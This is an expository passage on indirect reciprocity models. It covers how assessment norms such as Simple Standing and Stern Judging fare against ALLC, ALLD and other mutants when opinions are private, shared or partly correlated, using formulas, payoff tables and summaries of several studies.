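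In each round of the model, one randomly chosen observer sees what the donor does and replaces their old opinion of that donor. Murase and Hilbe also describe an equivalent version in which everyone acts as donor towards everyone else, and each observer then judges each person by one of that person's acts, picked at random. Either way, there is about one act for every opinion that changes, so two opinions hardly ever come from the same act. The proof assumes a large population and an assessment error rate μ above zero.

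### How residents see one another

Suppose that everyone is a discriminator and uses the same assessment rule. Ana is the donor, Ben the recipient and Cleo the only observer. Ana considers Ben good with probability h, and so does Cleo, independently of Ana. That gives four cases:

| Ana's opinion of Ben | Cleo's opinion of Ben | Probability | Ana's act | Chance that Cleo then considers Ana good |
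|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | h² | helps | R(G,C) |
| good | bad | h(1 − h) | helps | R(B,C) |
| bad | good | (1 − h)h | refuses | R(G,D) |
| bad | bad | (1 − h)² | refuses | R(B,D) |

In the long run the share of good opinions stays constant, so the chance that Cleo comes away with a good opinion of Ana must itself equal h:

h = h²R(G,C) + h(1 − h)[R(B,C) + R(G,D)] + (1 − h)²R(B,D)

This is a quadratic equation with exactly one solution between 0 and 1, whatever people thought of each other at the start.

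Under Simple Standing, Cleo disapproves of Ana in only one of the four cases (errors aside), namely when Ana refuses a Ben whom Cleo considers good. The equation then reduces to

1 − h = μ + (1 − 2μ)h(1 − h)

With μ = 0.02, the solution is h = 0.875, so residents help each other 87.5% of the time. The rate is 96% when everybody watches every act and 98% when everybody shares one opinion.

The shortfall is large for such a small error rate because each bad opinion leads to almost one other. Someone who holds a bad opinion refuses to help about once, on average, before replacing it. Each refusal creates a new bad opinion unless the observer also thinks badly of the recipient. Only these exceptions reduce the number of bad opinions, and they occur with probability (1 − h)². For small μ, the share of bad opinions therefore settles near the square root of μ. Even if observers misjudge only one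 act in 10,000, about 1% of opinions are bad.

### What a mutant can earn

Now add a rare mutant. The mutant may follow any action rule and any assessment rule, however complicated, because residents see only what the mutant does. Let p be the probability that the mutant helps a resident. An observer considers the mutant good with probability

after helping: hR(G,C) + (1 − h)R(B,C)

after refusing: hR(G,D) + (1 − h)R(B,D)

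In the Simple Standing example, these are 0.98 and 0.14. The second figure is above zero because an eighth of observers consider the recipient bad and approve of the refusal, and a few others make an error. The mutant's average goodness is therefore 0.98p + 0.14(1 − p), or 0.14 + 0.84p. Since the residents are discriminators, they also help the mutant this often.

The same steps work for every second-order norm, and the result is always a straight line:

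help received = P_b · p + P_0

P_0 is the help that a mutant receives without ever helping anyone. The slope P_b is the extra help that comes back for each act of help given:

P_b = [P(G) − P(B)] · r

The first factor measures how much residents favour people they consider good, and equals 1 if they are discriminators. The second, r, measures how much helping improves the mutant's chance of a good reputation. It is the difference between the chances of approval after helping and after refusing (0.98 − 0.14 in the example), and so averages over observers who consider the recipient good and observers who consider the recipient bad. The mutant's payoff follows directly:

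mutant's payoff = b(P_b · p + P_0) − cp = (bP_b − c)p + bP_0

If bP_b is larger than c, each additional act of help raises the mutant's payoff, so it does best by always helping, whereas if bP_b is smaller than c, it does best by never helping. Discriminators help some people and not others, so in either case a mutant can earn more than they do.

For Simple Standing, P_b is 0.84, so the best reply switches from ALLD to ALLC at b/c = 1/0.84, or about 1.19. Payoffs on either side of the switch look like this:

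| Strategy among Simple Standing residents | Helps | Receives help | Payoff at b = 3, c = 1 | Payoff at b = 1.1, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0% | 14% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Coin-tosser who helps half the time | 50% | 56% | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| Resident | 87.5% | 87.5% | 1.75 | 0.09 |
| ALLC | 100% | 98% | 1.94 | 0.08 |

At b = 3, ALLC earns 1.94, the same as it earned against Simple Standing under shared opinions. But the residents' payoff drops from 1.96, which was just enough to keep ALLC out, to 1.75, because residents now refuse to help people whom others consider good and lose reputation for it.

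The other three familiar rules fail too, each in its own way. At μ = 0.02 the formulas give:

| Resident's assessment rule | h | P_b | ALLC is the best reply if b/c exceeds | Residents' payoff at b = 3, c = 1 | Best mutant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.94 (ALLC) |
| Simple Standing | 0.875 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.75 | 1.94 (ALLC) |
| Stern Judging | 0.50 | 0 | never | 1.00 | 1.50 (ALLD) |
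| Shunning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 51 | 0.04 | 0.06 (ALLD) |

Under Stern Judging, half of the observers approve of any act of help and half disapprove, so helping does not improve the helper's reputation and would not be worthwhile however large the benefit. Under Shunning, almost everyone considers almost everyone bad, so an act of help rarely earns approval.

Murase and Hilbe checked the straight line in simulations of 100 people with μ = 0.02. In each run, 99 residents used one of these four rules. The remaining person either helped at a fixed rate between 0 and 1, regardless of the recipient, or followed some other second-order norm. In every case, the help this person received fell on the predicted line.

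The same formula applies to unconditional residents. They treat good and bad people alike, so P_b is zero and ALLD is the best reply to both ALLC and ALLD, as it is under shared opinions.

### Why a donor's own opinion is no guide

When opinions were shared, the helping condition and the refusing condition could both hold because the donor knew whether onlookers considered the recipient good or bad.

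Cleo will judge Ana by what Cleo thinks of Ben. When opinions are independent, Ana can't infer this from her own opinion of him, because the chance that Cleo considers Ben good is h whether or not Ana does. Helping him therefore improves Ana's standing with Cleo by the same amount, r, in both cases.

Cleo's good opinion of Ana is also worth about one act of help, b, as a good reputation was when opinions were shared. Only Cleo changes her mind about Ana, and she is one person among many, but she keeps her new opinion for a long time because she rarely sees Ana act. On average, she is the donor to Ana about once before she next revises that opinion.

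Both conditions therefore depend on how bP_b compares with c. For discrimination to be the best reply, bP_b would have to be above c when Ana likes Ben and below c when she doesn't, which is impossible because bP_b is the same in both cases. Ana would gain from matching her behaviour to *Cleo's* opinion of Ben, but she has no access to it.

Cleo can't tell whether Ana refused Ben because of his reputation or at random, because a discriminator's refusals are split between people Cleo likes and people she dislikes in the same proportions as those of someone who refuses at random. This gives a second way to prove the theorem. A mutant could ignore reputations and help everyone with the probability at which residents help each other, which is 87.5% in the Simple Standing example. Residents would regard this mutant exactly as they regard one another, so the mutant would earn the same as they do.

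Murase and Hilbe show that the tie persists in any mixture of residents and random helpers, and their simulations of Simple Standing confirm it. When everyone watches every act, Simple Standing residents earn more than random helpers. Under solitary observation, selection favors neither people who follow a norm nor people who help at random at the norm's average rate, so either group can replace the other by chance.

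### Generous scoring and other ties

Neither ALLC nor ALLD has an advantage when bP_b equals c exactly, because the payoff line is then flat and every mutant earns bP_0, as the residents do. Such a norm is called an equalizer. Simple Standing is an equalizer at b/c = 1/0.84, but only by coincidence, since a slightly larger or smaller benefit makes the payoffs unequal.

Generous Scoring, by contrast, adjusts its own leniency to the costs and benefits. It approves of all help and of a share q of refusals, whoever the recipient is. Helping therefore improves a donor's chance of a good reputation by the same amount with every observer, namely (1 − 2μ)(1 − q) after allowing for assessment errors. Setting b times this amount equal to c gives

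q = 1 − c/[(1 − 2μ)b]

With b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, observers forgive about 65% of refusals. An observer then considers a donor good with probability 0.98 after help and 0.647 after a refusal. In a population of discriminators who judge in this way, h is 0.97. The payoffs are:

- residents: 2 × 0.97 = 1.94
- ALLC: 3 × 0.98 − 1 = 1.94
- ALLD: 3 × 0.647 = 1.94

Residents help each other far more often than under Simple Standing, and no mutant can outperform them. But ALLD would have the advantage if observers forgave 70% of refusals, and ALLC would if they forgave 60%.

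The formula for q is the same as the one Glynatsi and colleagues give for shared opinions, as expected for a first-order rule, because an observer who ignores the recipient's reputation can't disagree with the donor about it. Glynatsi and colleagues also define a second-order equalizer, Cautious Scoring. Observers who use it judge donors to good recipients as they would under Generous Scoring, but they never approve of refusing a bad recipient and only sometimes approve of helping one. Cautious Scoring also satisfies bP_b = c, but equalizers guarantee only a tie, not a high level of helping. At the same parameter values, only half of all opinions are good and everyone earns 1.00.

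*A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Generous Scoring as a counterpart to Generous Tit-for-Tat, a direct reciprocity strategy that always returns help and sometimes forgives a refusal. In the paper's model, pairs of players play a game in which each can help the other. A parameter sets how much players consider what others did to third parties, from not at all (direct reciprocity) to fully (indirect reciprocity). Everyone observes every game, but each onlooker may misread an act, so opinions are private.

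For each setting of this parameter, Schmid and colleagues found exactly one strategy of this simple kind that sustains full cooperation when errors are rare and is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning nobody can gain by deviating alone. When reciprocity is fully indirect, this strategy is Generous Scoring. It is an equilibrium against all possible mutants, including those that remember and use far more information than the residents do.

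The result surprised researchers, who had long thought that first-order rules could not sustain cooperation. Unlike Image Scoring, Generous Scoring overlooks some refusals, so that the expected loss of reputation from refusing exactly matches the cost saved. Schmid and colleagues compare how likely two people must be to meet again for each kind of reciprocity to work. By their formulas, in a population of 50 with b = 5, c = 1 and no errors, Generous Tit-for-Tat requires at least a 20% chance of meeting again, while Generous Scoring requires only about 0.5%.

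They also simulated populations in which people copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. Strategies similar to Generous Scoring evolved without anyone calculating q, but only when information was reliable and new strategies rarely appeared. Cooperation through indirect reciprocity declined quickly once about one new strategy appeared per generation.

### Why a tie is weaker than stability

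Generous Scoring is a Nash equilibrium but not an ESS, because deviants earn as much as the residents and can spread by neutral drift. Suppose ALLD has drifted up to 10% of the population in the example above. Discriminators still help ALLD players about 65% of the time and get nothing back from them. The discriminators' average payoff drops to 1.65, while ALLD players earn 1.75, so selection now favours the further spread of ALLD. Drift towards ALLC is less dangerous, because at a share of 10% ALLC players earn slightly less than the discriminators.

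The tie also depends on help being worth b to the recipient whatever the recipient does in return, as it is in the donation game. Many real interactions lack this property. For instance, two people who both contribute may achieve more than the sum of their separate efforts. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) covers all two-person games in which individual and collective interests conflict, and studies strategies that respond only to a person's last action, as Generous Scoring does.

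Hübner and colleagues proved that, among strategies that can use third-party information, only unconditional ones such as always defecting (ALLD) are equilibria when there are more than two players, errors occur, and the effects of two people's actions don't simply add up. They constructed a deviating strategy that does better by keeping a longer memory and exploiting patterns in how different pairs of people have behaved.

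Equalizers exist again if observers also consider what the other party did in the interaction they are judging. Hübner and colleagues showed that, with this extra information, equalizers exist in every such game even when opinions are private, provided that errors are rare enough and people are likely enough to interact again. In the donation game, the extra information makes no difference because these more complex equalizers exist exactly when the simple ones do.

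Even so, deviants do no worse than residents, so none of these equilibria is an ESS. Hübner and colleagues point out that evolutionary stability is a demanding standard in repeated games generally. No strategy meets it in a game that repeats forever without errors. This makes the failure of any one norm less surprising, but it doesn't explain why Simple Standing fails under solitary observation, because Simple Standing is an ESS in the same game with the same errors when everyone shares one opinion.

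### How far the theorem reaches

The derivation above covers second-order norms with two reputations, good and bad. In the supplement to their paper, Murase and Hilbe extend it to any number of grades of reputation. The share of good opinions becomes a list of shares, one for each grade, and the assessment rule becomes two tables giving the chance of each new grade after helping and after refusing. The mutant's payoff is still linear in p, so ALLC or ALLD is still a best reply.

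Two norms that use a neutral grade between good and bad illustrate this. Both are cooperative ESSs when opinions are shared. Under solitary observation, simulated mutants again fell on a straight line.

In the published article, Murase and Hilbe state that the conclusion also holds for higher-order norms and for norms under which an act changes the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. They infer this from the independence of opinions and don't derive each case separately. Under a third-order rule, an observer's old opinion of the donor influences the new one, so the relation between help given and help received can be nonlinear. The best helping rate might then lie between 0 and 1, so neither ALLC nor ALLD is necessarily a best reply. However, the argument from random helpers doesn't require a linear relation. If observers can't distinguish a norm's followers from people who help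 at random at the same rate, both groups earn the same payoff, and the norm isn't an ESS.

The theorem also assumes that at most two strategies are present at a time, so it leaves open whether a mixture, such as Simple Standing with ALLC, could be stable.

### An exhaustive search with and without errors

*The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (Perret, Krellner and Han, 2021), an earlier numerical study, seems at first to contradict the theorem. It covered all 256 third-order assessment rules under private assessment. The study combined each rule with a discriminating action rule, added ALLC and ALLD, and tested each of the resulting 258 strategies as resident against all the others. Mutants could therefore differ in how they judged as well as in how they acted. The analysis assumes an infinitely large population and only a few observers per act, which makes opinions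 practically independent. In simulations with 100 people and one observer per act, the predicted share of good opinions differed from the simulated share by 0.014 on average when errors were negligible, and by 0.005 when they weren't.

With errors set to zero, Perret and colleagues found 15 cooperative strategies that they classified as ESSs whether 10%, 50% or 90% of opinions were good at the start. All 15 approve of a good donor who helps, even if the recipient is bad. This excludes Stern Judging and half of the leading eight. The 15 differ in how they treat someone who refuses to help good people:

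| Number of strategies | Judgement of a donor who refuses a good recipient | How often residents help an ALLD mutant | Benefit required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, including Simple Standing | always bad | never | b > c |
| 7 | bad if the donor was good, good if the donor was bad | half the time | b > 2c |
| 4 | good if the donor was good, bad if the donor was bad | about as often as opinions were good at the start | depends on initial opinions |

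The last column is calculated from the one before it. Residents earn b − c. If they help an ALLD mutant half the time, the mutant earns b/2, so b must be at least twice c to keep it out. In the last group, a persistent defector roughly keeps its initial reputation. If 90% of initial opinions are good, b/c must exceed 10.

Once Perret and colleagues added errors, all 15 cooperative strategies lost their stability. Only ALLD remained.

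The error-free analysis is consistent with the theorem for two reasons. First, without errors, a Simple Standing population reaches h = 1, so everyone always helps. Residents are then at the end of the payoff line, where p = 1, and an ALLC mutant can't help more often than they do. An ALLD mutant earns nothing. So instead of the theorem's strict winner, there is a tie between the residents and ALLC.

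The second feature is how Perret and colleagues treat ties. They count a mutant as repelled if its payoff equals the resident's, reasoning that drift can't carry a mutant to success in an infinitely large population. They also treat payoff differences below 0.0001 as zero. Under the strict definition of an ESS, ALLC alone would have disqualified all 15.

Even a very small error rate breaks the tie in favor of ALLC. If observers misjudge one act in 10,000, Simple Standing residents help each other about 99% of the time, and at b = 3 and c = 1 an ALLC mutant earns about 0.02 more than they do, roughly 200 times the search's tolerance for payoff differences. Perret and colleagues similarly conclude that the leniency that leads these populations to full cooperation also leaves them open to invasion when mistakes occur.

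Their search with errors also supports the extension to third-order rules, for which Murase and Hilbe gave only a general argument. It goes slightly further, because ties counted in the residents' favour, so every cooperative strategy that failed must have lost outright to at least one of the other 257.

A strategy that fails this test may still be common in practice. Perret and colleagues compared the payoffs of mutants and residents at b/c = 20 with errors present. One strategy from the last group in the table wasn't an ESS but did better against most mutants than ALLD did. They suggest that it could be more common than ALLD where chance affects which strategies spread.

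## The invasion test when opinions partly agree

Discriminators fail under solitary observation because a donor's opinion of a recipient doesn't predict the observer's opinion. Most real groups fall between this case and fully shared opinions, where the two always match. Murase and Hilbe derived a single test for the whole range, which requires only the norm, the benefit, the cost, the average goodness h and the agreement measure h_G. The test is the same whether people agree because they watched the same acts, gossiped, or consulted an institution that publishes reputations.

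### What a donor gains by helping

Let Ana be a rare mutant who uses the residents' assessment rule and errs as often as they do, so her opinions match Cleo's as often as any two residents' opinions match. She may act differently from the residents, helping recipients she considers good with probability P′(G) and those she considers bad with probability P′(B).

The effect of Ana's act on her reputation depends on what Cleo, the observer, thinks of Ben, the recipient. Murase and Hilbe define two quantities:

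Δ_G = [R(G,C) − R(G,D)] · [P(G) − P(B)]

Δ_B = [R(B,C) − R(B,D)] · [P(G) − P(B)]

If Cleo considers Ben good, helping him instead of refusing raises the chance that Cleo later helps Ana by Δ_G. If Cleo considers him bad, it raises that chance by Δ_B, which can be negative. The factor P(G) − P(B) equals 1 when the residents are discriminators, as they are in everything that follows. Helping therefore changes Ana's payoff by bΔ_G − c or by bΔ_B − c. She doesn't know which of the two applies, but her own opinion of Ben shifts the odds:

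| Ana's opinion of Ben | Cleo's opinion of Ben | Probability | Ana's gain from helping instead of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | h·h_G | bΔ_G − c |
| good | bad | h(1 − h_G) | bΔ_B − c |
| bad | good | h(1 − h_G) | bΔ_G − c |
| bad | bad | 1 − 2h + h·h_G | bΔ_B − c |

Weighting each gain by its probability and adding up the two rows in which Ana considers Ben good gives α_G. The two rows in which she considers him bad give α_B:

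α_G = h·h_G(bΔ_G − c) + h(1 − h_G)(bΔ_B − c)

α_B = h(1 − h_G)(bΔ_G − c) + (1 − 2h + h·h_G)(bΔ_B − c)

Each α is the net gain from helping people of whom the donor has that opinion, multiplied by how often the donor meets them. Ana's payoff is then

mutant's payoff = α_G · P′(G) + α_B · P′(B) + constant

where the constant is what she would earn by never helping. Since the payoff rises or falls in a straight line with each probability, her best reply is to help everyone she considers good if α_G is positive and none of them if it is negative. The same goes for α_B and people she considers bad. Discriminating is the unique best reply exactly when α_G > 0 and α_B < 0. If both are positive, ALLC does best, and if both are negative, ALLD does.

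The formula also shows that only two challengers, ALLD and ALLC, need to be checked. A discriminator earns α_G more than ALLD, and ALLC earns α_B more than a discriminator. A second-order norm that beats both challengers therefore beats every other way of acting on the same opinions, including randomized ones.

Dividing each α by the frequency of the meetings it covers gives the gain per meeting, which is easier to read:

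α_G / h = b[h_G·Δ_G + (1 − h_G)Δ_B] − c

α_B / (1 − h) = b[h_B·Δ_G + (1 − h_B)Δ_B] − c

As before, h_B is the chance that Cleo considers Ben good if Ana considers him bad. The two lines differ only in how likely Ana should think it is that Cleo considers Ben good.

### What agreement contributes

With shared opinions, h_G = 1 and h_B = 0, so the test reduces to bΔ_G > c and bΔ_B < c, which are the helping and refusing conditions that Glynatsi and colleagues state for public assessment. With independent opinions, h_G and h_B both equal h, so the two gains per meeting are equal. Because they can't have opposite signs, discriminating is never the unique best reply, as the independence proof showed in a different way.

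Subtracting one gain per meeting from the other shows what happens in between:

α_G / h − α_B / (1 − h) = b(h_G − h_B)(Δ_G − Δ_B)

The difference h_G − h_B is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two people's opinions of a third. It is 0 when opinions are independent and 1 when they are shared. The difference Δ_G − Δ_B depends on the assessment rule, and it increases the more the rule favours helping good people over helping bad people. Both differences must be positive for discriminators to be stable, and their product is the width of the range in which c/b must lie.

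This product also explains why random helpers can earn as much as residents under solitary observation but not otherwise. A mutant who ignores reputations and helps at the residents' average rate earns less than they do by h(1 − h) · b(h_G − h_B)(Δ_G − Δ_B), which is zero when opinions are uncorrelated.

### Simple Standing with everyone watching

Under Simple Standing, Δ_G = 1 − 2μ and Δ_B = 0, because observers who consider the recipient bad approve of the donor either way. The two conditions become

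b(1 − 2μ)h_G > c and b(1 − 2μ)h_B < c

When everyone watches every act and errors are rare, h ≈ 1 − 2μ and h_G ≈ 1 − μ, so h_B = h(1 − h_G)/(1 − h) is about ½. This matches the even chance, noted earlier, that an onlooker shares a donor's bad opinion.

When Ana considers someone bad, half the time she is mistaken about someone with an excellent reputation, and refusing to help him damages her standing with nearly everyone. The other half of the time, nearly everyone agrees with her and refusing does her no harm. On average, refusing saves her c but loses her about b/2 in future help, so she gains by refusing only if b/c is below about 2. She gains by helping someone she considers good even if b/c is only slightly above 1, because onlookers almost always share a good opinion.

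Fewer errors don't raise the upper limit, because slips and deserved bad reputations become rarer at the same rate. Murase and Hilbe show that under Simple Standing, h and h_G both approach 1 as errors vanish, however many people watch each act. Yet the stable range of b/c approaches 1 to infinity when opinions are shared and 1 to 2 when everyone watches each act and judges it privately, and it shrinks to nothing when there is a single observer. The ranges differ because h_B approaches 0, ½ and 1 in these three cases. People can therefore agree almost perfectly about whom they like even when one person's bad opinion of someone is a poor predictor of what others think.

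With μ = 0.02, the first-order values are h = 0.96 and h_G = 0.98, which give h_B = 0.48. The window then runs from 1/(0.96 × 0.98) to 1/(0.96 × 0.48), or from about 1.06 to 2.17. The upper end is sensitive to rounding because h_B is a ratio of two small numbers. The full goodness distribution gives h_B = 0.52 and lowers the upper end to 2.01. Payoffs calculated from the full distribution, with c = 1, show how each end works:

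| Benefit b | Simple Standing resident | ALLC mutant | ALLD mutant | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | ALLD |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.09 | resident |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.94 | 0.17 | ALLC |

The example used so far, b = 3, lies outside the window. Private judgement lowers the residents' payoff from 1.96 to 1.92, which is enough to let ALLC invade, although residents still help each other 96% of the time. Even inside the window, residents earn only slightly more than ALLC (0.01 more when b = 1.5), though they earn much more than ALLD.

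Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, reached the same limits without using h_G. They calculated the reputations of ALLC and ALLD mutants directly from the distribution of goodness and found that Simple Standing resists both for 1 < b/c < 2 when assessment errors are rare and there are no implementation errors. They trace the upper limit to the fact that Simple Standing approves of people who help bad recipients. This stops disagreements from spreading, but it also gives ALLC an excellent reputation.

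### Why Stern Judging fails

Stern Judging should have an advantage here, because it disapproves of helping bad people. Δ_B is −(1 − 2μ), so Δ_G − Δ_B is twice as large as under Simple Standing. The gain from helping someone the donor considers good is

α_G / h = b(1 − 2μ)(2h_G − 1) − c

When opinions are private and everyone is watching, h_G is 0.5. The term containing b disappears and only −c is left, as under solitary observation, so ALLD invades however large the benefit is.

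This is also true of the two equal camps that Stern Judging can produce when errors are very rare. When an ALLD mutant refuses to help someone, that person's camp comes to see the mutant as bad and the other camp comes to see it as good. Half of the population therefore helps the mutant, the same share that helps each resident, and the mutant avoids the cost of helping.

The four familiar rules fit the same pattern. With μ = 0.02, private opinions and a full audience, the formulas give:

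| Assessment rule | Δ_G | Δ_B | Correlation, h_G − h_B | Stable range of b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | none |
| Simple Standing | 0.96 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.06 to 2.01 |
| Stern Judging | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 | none |
| Shunning | 0.96 | 0 | below 0.001 | about 50 to 51 |

Simple Standing is the only one of the four norms that both keeps opinions usefully aligned and gives donors a useful incentive to treat good and bad recipients differently. Image Scoring keeps opinions closely aligned but provides no such incentive. Stern Judging provides the strongest incentive, but donors have no idea whom the onlookers consider bad.

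### How the stable range widens

If something brings opinions closer together than watching alone does, the range widens for both leading-eight rules in the table. For a given rule, h follows from h_G, since the share of good opinions must stay constant from one round to the next. For Simple Standing and Stern Judging respectively, Murase and Hilbe obtain

h = (1 − μ) / [2(1 − μ) − (1 − 2μ)h_G]

h = (1 − μ) / [1 + 2(1 − 2μ)(1 − h_G)]

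Inserting these into the test at μ = 0.02 gives:

| h_G | Simple Standing: h | Simple Standing: stable b/c | Stern Judging: h | Stern Judging: stable b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 | none |
| 0.75 | – | – | 0.66 | above 2.08 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | none | 0.79 | above 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.10 to 1.45 | 0.89 | above 1.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.05 to 3.15 | 0.96 | above 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.98 | above 1.04 | 0.98 | above 1.04 |

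The dashes mark levels of agreement that Simple Standing never reaches, because its h_G is already 0.875 when opinions are independent. Stern Judging has no upper limit at any level of agreement. Murase and Hilbe prove that ALLC can't invade it, so it only has to resist ALLD. At b/c = 3, Stern Judging is stable once h_G exceeds about 0.67, while Simple Standing needs about 0.99. Stern Judging is therefore more robust than Simple Standing if some outside force aligns opinions, but unstable if people rely only on their own observations. This largely explains why models with public assessment tend to favour strict norms and models with private assessment tend to favour lenient ones.

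Murase and Hilbe also tested rules between the two by varying the probability that an observer approves of someone who helps a bad recipient, from 0 (Stern Judging) to 1 (Simple Standing). For each value, they simulated 100 people with μ = 0.02 and everyone watching, measured h and h_G, and calculated the stable range. Then they placed a single ALLC or ALLD player in the population and looked for the benefit at which it earned as much as the residents. These benefits matched the limits of the calculated range. Because h and h_G came from the simulations, the match confirms the stability test but not any theory of how much people will agree.

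A little leniency, with an approval probability of about one half, was enough for residents to help each other roughly 90% of the time. At that rate of helping, the formulas give a stable range from about 1.15 to about 3, wider than Simple Standing's. Greater leniency raised cooperation further but lowered the upper limit of the range, because ALLC players were penalized less.

Murase and Hilbe then used the rule with an approval probability of one half and reduced the share of people who see each act. Agreement fell and the stable range narrowed, then disappeared as the audience shrank towards a single observer.

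### Refusal as punishment

A discriminator who refuses to help a bad person is in effect punishing them, which backfires if onlookers don't share the bad opinion. Murase and Hilbe compare this to research on when groups can punish someone who breaks a norm. They cite Dalkiran, Hoffman and colleagues (2012). *Common Knowledge and State-Dependent Equilibria* studies *coordination games*, where each player does best by doing what the other does.

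Suppose two people have seen an offence and each can punish or ignore it. If both punish, each gains 1. Someone who punishes alone loses 2, and someone who ignores the offence gets 0. Punishing is worthwhile only for a person who is at least two-thirds sure that the other will punish too. The same is true for the other person, so even if both saw the offence, each must be sufficiently confident that the other saw it, that the other is sufficiently confident of this in turn, and so on.

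This condition is called *common p-belief*. An event is *evident p-belief* if, whenever it happens, everyone assigns it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if such an event has happened and, whenever it does, everyone also assigns the fact a probability of at least p. With p = 1, this is essentially common knowledge. Dalkiran and colleagues prove that two players can behave differently in different circumstances if and only if suitable events of this kind exist. The payoffs determine the required p, which is two thirds for punishing in the example.

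Simple Standing has a similar threshold. Its second condition implies that a donor should refuse only if the chance that an onlooker shares the donor's bad opinion of the recipient, 1 − h_B, exceeds 1 − c/[(1 − 2μ)b]. At b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, this threshold is 65%, but the chance is only 48% when a full audience observes privately.

The parallel with the coordination game is limited. In that game, each person's best choice depends on what the other will do, and therefore on an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Here, Cleo judges Ana by a fixed rule and her own opinion of Ben. Ana has to guess only that opinion, so one conditional probability is enough for the test.

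### Limits of the test

Image Scoring shows that agreement isn't sufficient, and a much larger search confirms it. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, examined 1,048,576 norms under public assessment, where agreement is complete. Their observers can consider both players' reputations and actions. Only one cluster of 1,024 norms combined high cooperation with high stability against other action rules, averaged over three classes of game. This is a harder test than the donation game alone, in which Simple Standing is also stable under public assessment.

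Under all 1,024 norms, donors in good standing help good people and refuse bad ones, and players earn a good reputation exactly when they act as the norm prescribes, provided the other player follows it too. Among the second-order rules in the tables above, only Stern Judging meets this description. It excels with shared opinions because it judges every departure from the norm as bad, which requires observers to know the recipient's reputation in every case. When opinions are private, observers who disagree about a recipient therefore also disagree about the donor. Peña and colleagues don't model private opinions, so their ranking can't be carried over to that case.

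The value of h_G depends on the group's norm, so it can't be treated as an independent parameter. With the same audience, h_G is 0.98 under Simple Standing and 0.50 under Stern Judging. Changing the norm changes both the rewards for helping and the level of agreement, so a modeller has to calculate or simulate h_G separately for each norm and each way of spreading information.

Group size alone doesn't reduce agreement in the model. If everyone watches every act, h_G under Simple Standing stays near 0.98 in an arbitrarily large population. Murase and Hilbe suggest more broadly that the difficulty of aligning opinions limits the size of groups that can sustain cooperation. This depends on the further, plausible assumption that a smaller share of a larger group sees or hears about any given act.

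The most serious gap concerns mutants who judge differently, because the formulas for α_G and α_B assume that a mutant's opinions match the residents' as well as the residents' match each other's. A mutant who could better guess what onlookers think would earn more. The simplest example is a mutant who follows Simple Standing but never makes an assessment error. If everyone else has an error rate of μ = 0.02 and b/c = 1.5, which is well inside the stable range, this mutant would refuse to help only people whom nearly everyone considers bad, and would earn 0.49 compared with the residents' 0.48. The models exclude this mutant by giving everyone the same error rate, but they can't exclude mutants with other assessment rules in the same way. Murase and Hilbe acknowledge that a mutant whose rule leads to closer agreement might be able to invade a norm that passes their test.

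## Which judging rules resist invasion when everyone sees the same acts

In their 2023 paper on invasion, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki included mutants who judge by a different rule. They tested all 16 second-order assessment rules in populations where everyone watches every act and judges it privately. Only Simple Standing combined stability with a high level of helping.

### Sixteen rules against one another

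Everybody in this model is a discriminator, so residents and mutants differ only in how they judge. Each person has two goodness values, the share of residents who consider them good and the share of mutants who do. When a donor acts, each group's judging rule determines the donor's new value in that group. A single act therefore changes both values, so the calculation has to follow them together.

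The payoffs depend on three long-run averages. Residents consider one another good with probability h and consider mutants good with probability H, while mutants consider residents good with probability g. Since discriminators help exactly the people they consider good (there are no implementation errors here), the payoffs are

resident: (b − c)h

mutant: bH − cg

A mutant with a harsher rule has a lower g, so it saves some of the cost of helping. Whether it comes out ahead depends on how far H falls, which depends on whom the mutant refuses to help.

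Two of the 16 rules give the same verdict whatever the donor did and whoever the recipient was. ALLG judges everyone good and ALLB judges everyone bad, apart from assessment errors. Stern Judging and the three other rules that give everyone a goodness of one half behave identically, both as residents and as mutants. That leaves 13 distinct rules and 156 pairings of a resident with a mutant. Only three rules can resist all the others:

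| Resident rule | Stable range of b/c at μ = 0.1 | Invader below the range | Invader above the range | How often residents help, for small μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 1.92 to 4.38 | Image Scoring | ALLG | about 1 − 2μ |
| Shunning | 5.96 to 6.43 | ALLB | Image Scoring | about μ |
| ALLB | any | none | none | μ |

The stable range of Simple Standing widens as errors become rarer. Simulations of 10,000 people, 3% of them mutants, gave limits close to the calculated ones.

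Image Scoring can be invaded here too, for the same reason as before. At μ = 0.1, every rule that approves of at least three of the four combinations of act and recipient invades it when b/c is above 1.25, and every rule that approves of at most one invades it when b/c is below 1.25. This threshold is 1/(1 − 2μ), the value of b/c at which the gain from helping equals its cost.

Under Stern Judging, residents consider everyone good with probability one half, whatever that person does. A mutant who helps with probability g therefore earns b/2 − cg, which is more than the residents earn if g is below one half. This is true of mutants following ALLB, Shunning or any of the three other rules that approve of only one combination, at every benefit and every error rate. At b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, an ALLB mutant earns 1.48 and the residents earn 1.00. Glynatsi and colleagues showed that Simple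 Standing and Stern Judging have exactly the same stability threshold when opinions are shared, so private judgement accounts for the whole difference between them.

Simple Standing residents, by contrast, can still easily recognise an ALLB mutant. At μ = 0.02, they consider one another good 96% of the time and the mutant good about 8% of the time.

### Why the closest challenger isn't a defector

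At μ = 0.1, ALLB can invade Simple Standing only if b/c is below 1.42. The lower limit of the stable range is 1.92 because Image Scoring can invade at higher values of b/c than ALLB can.

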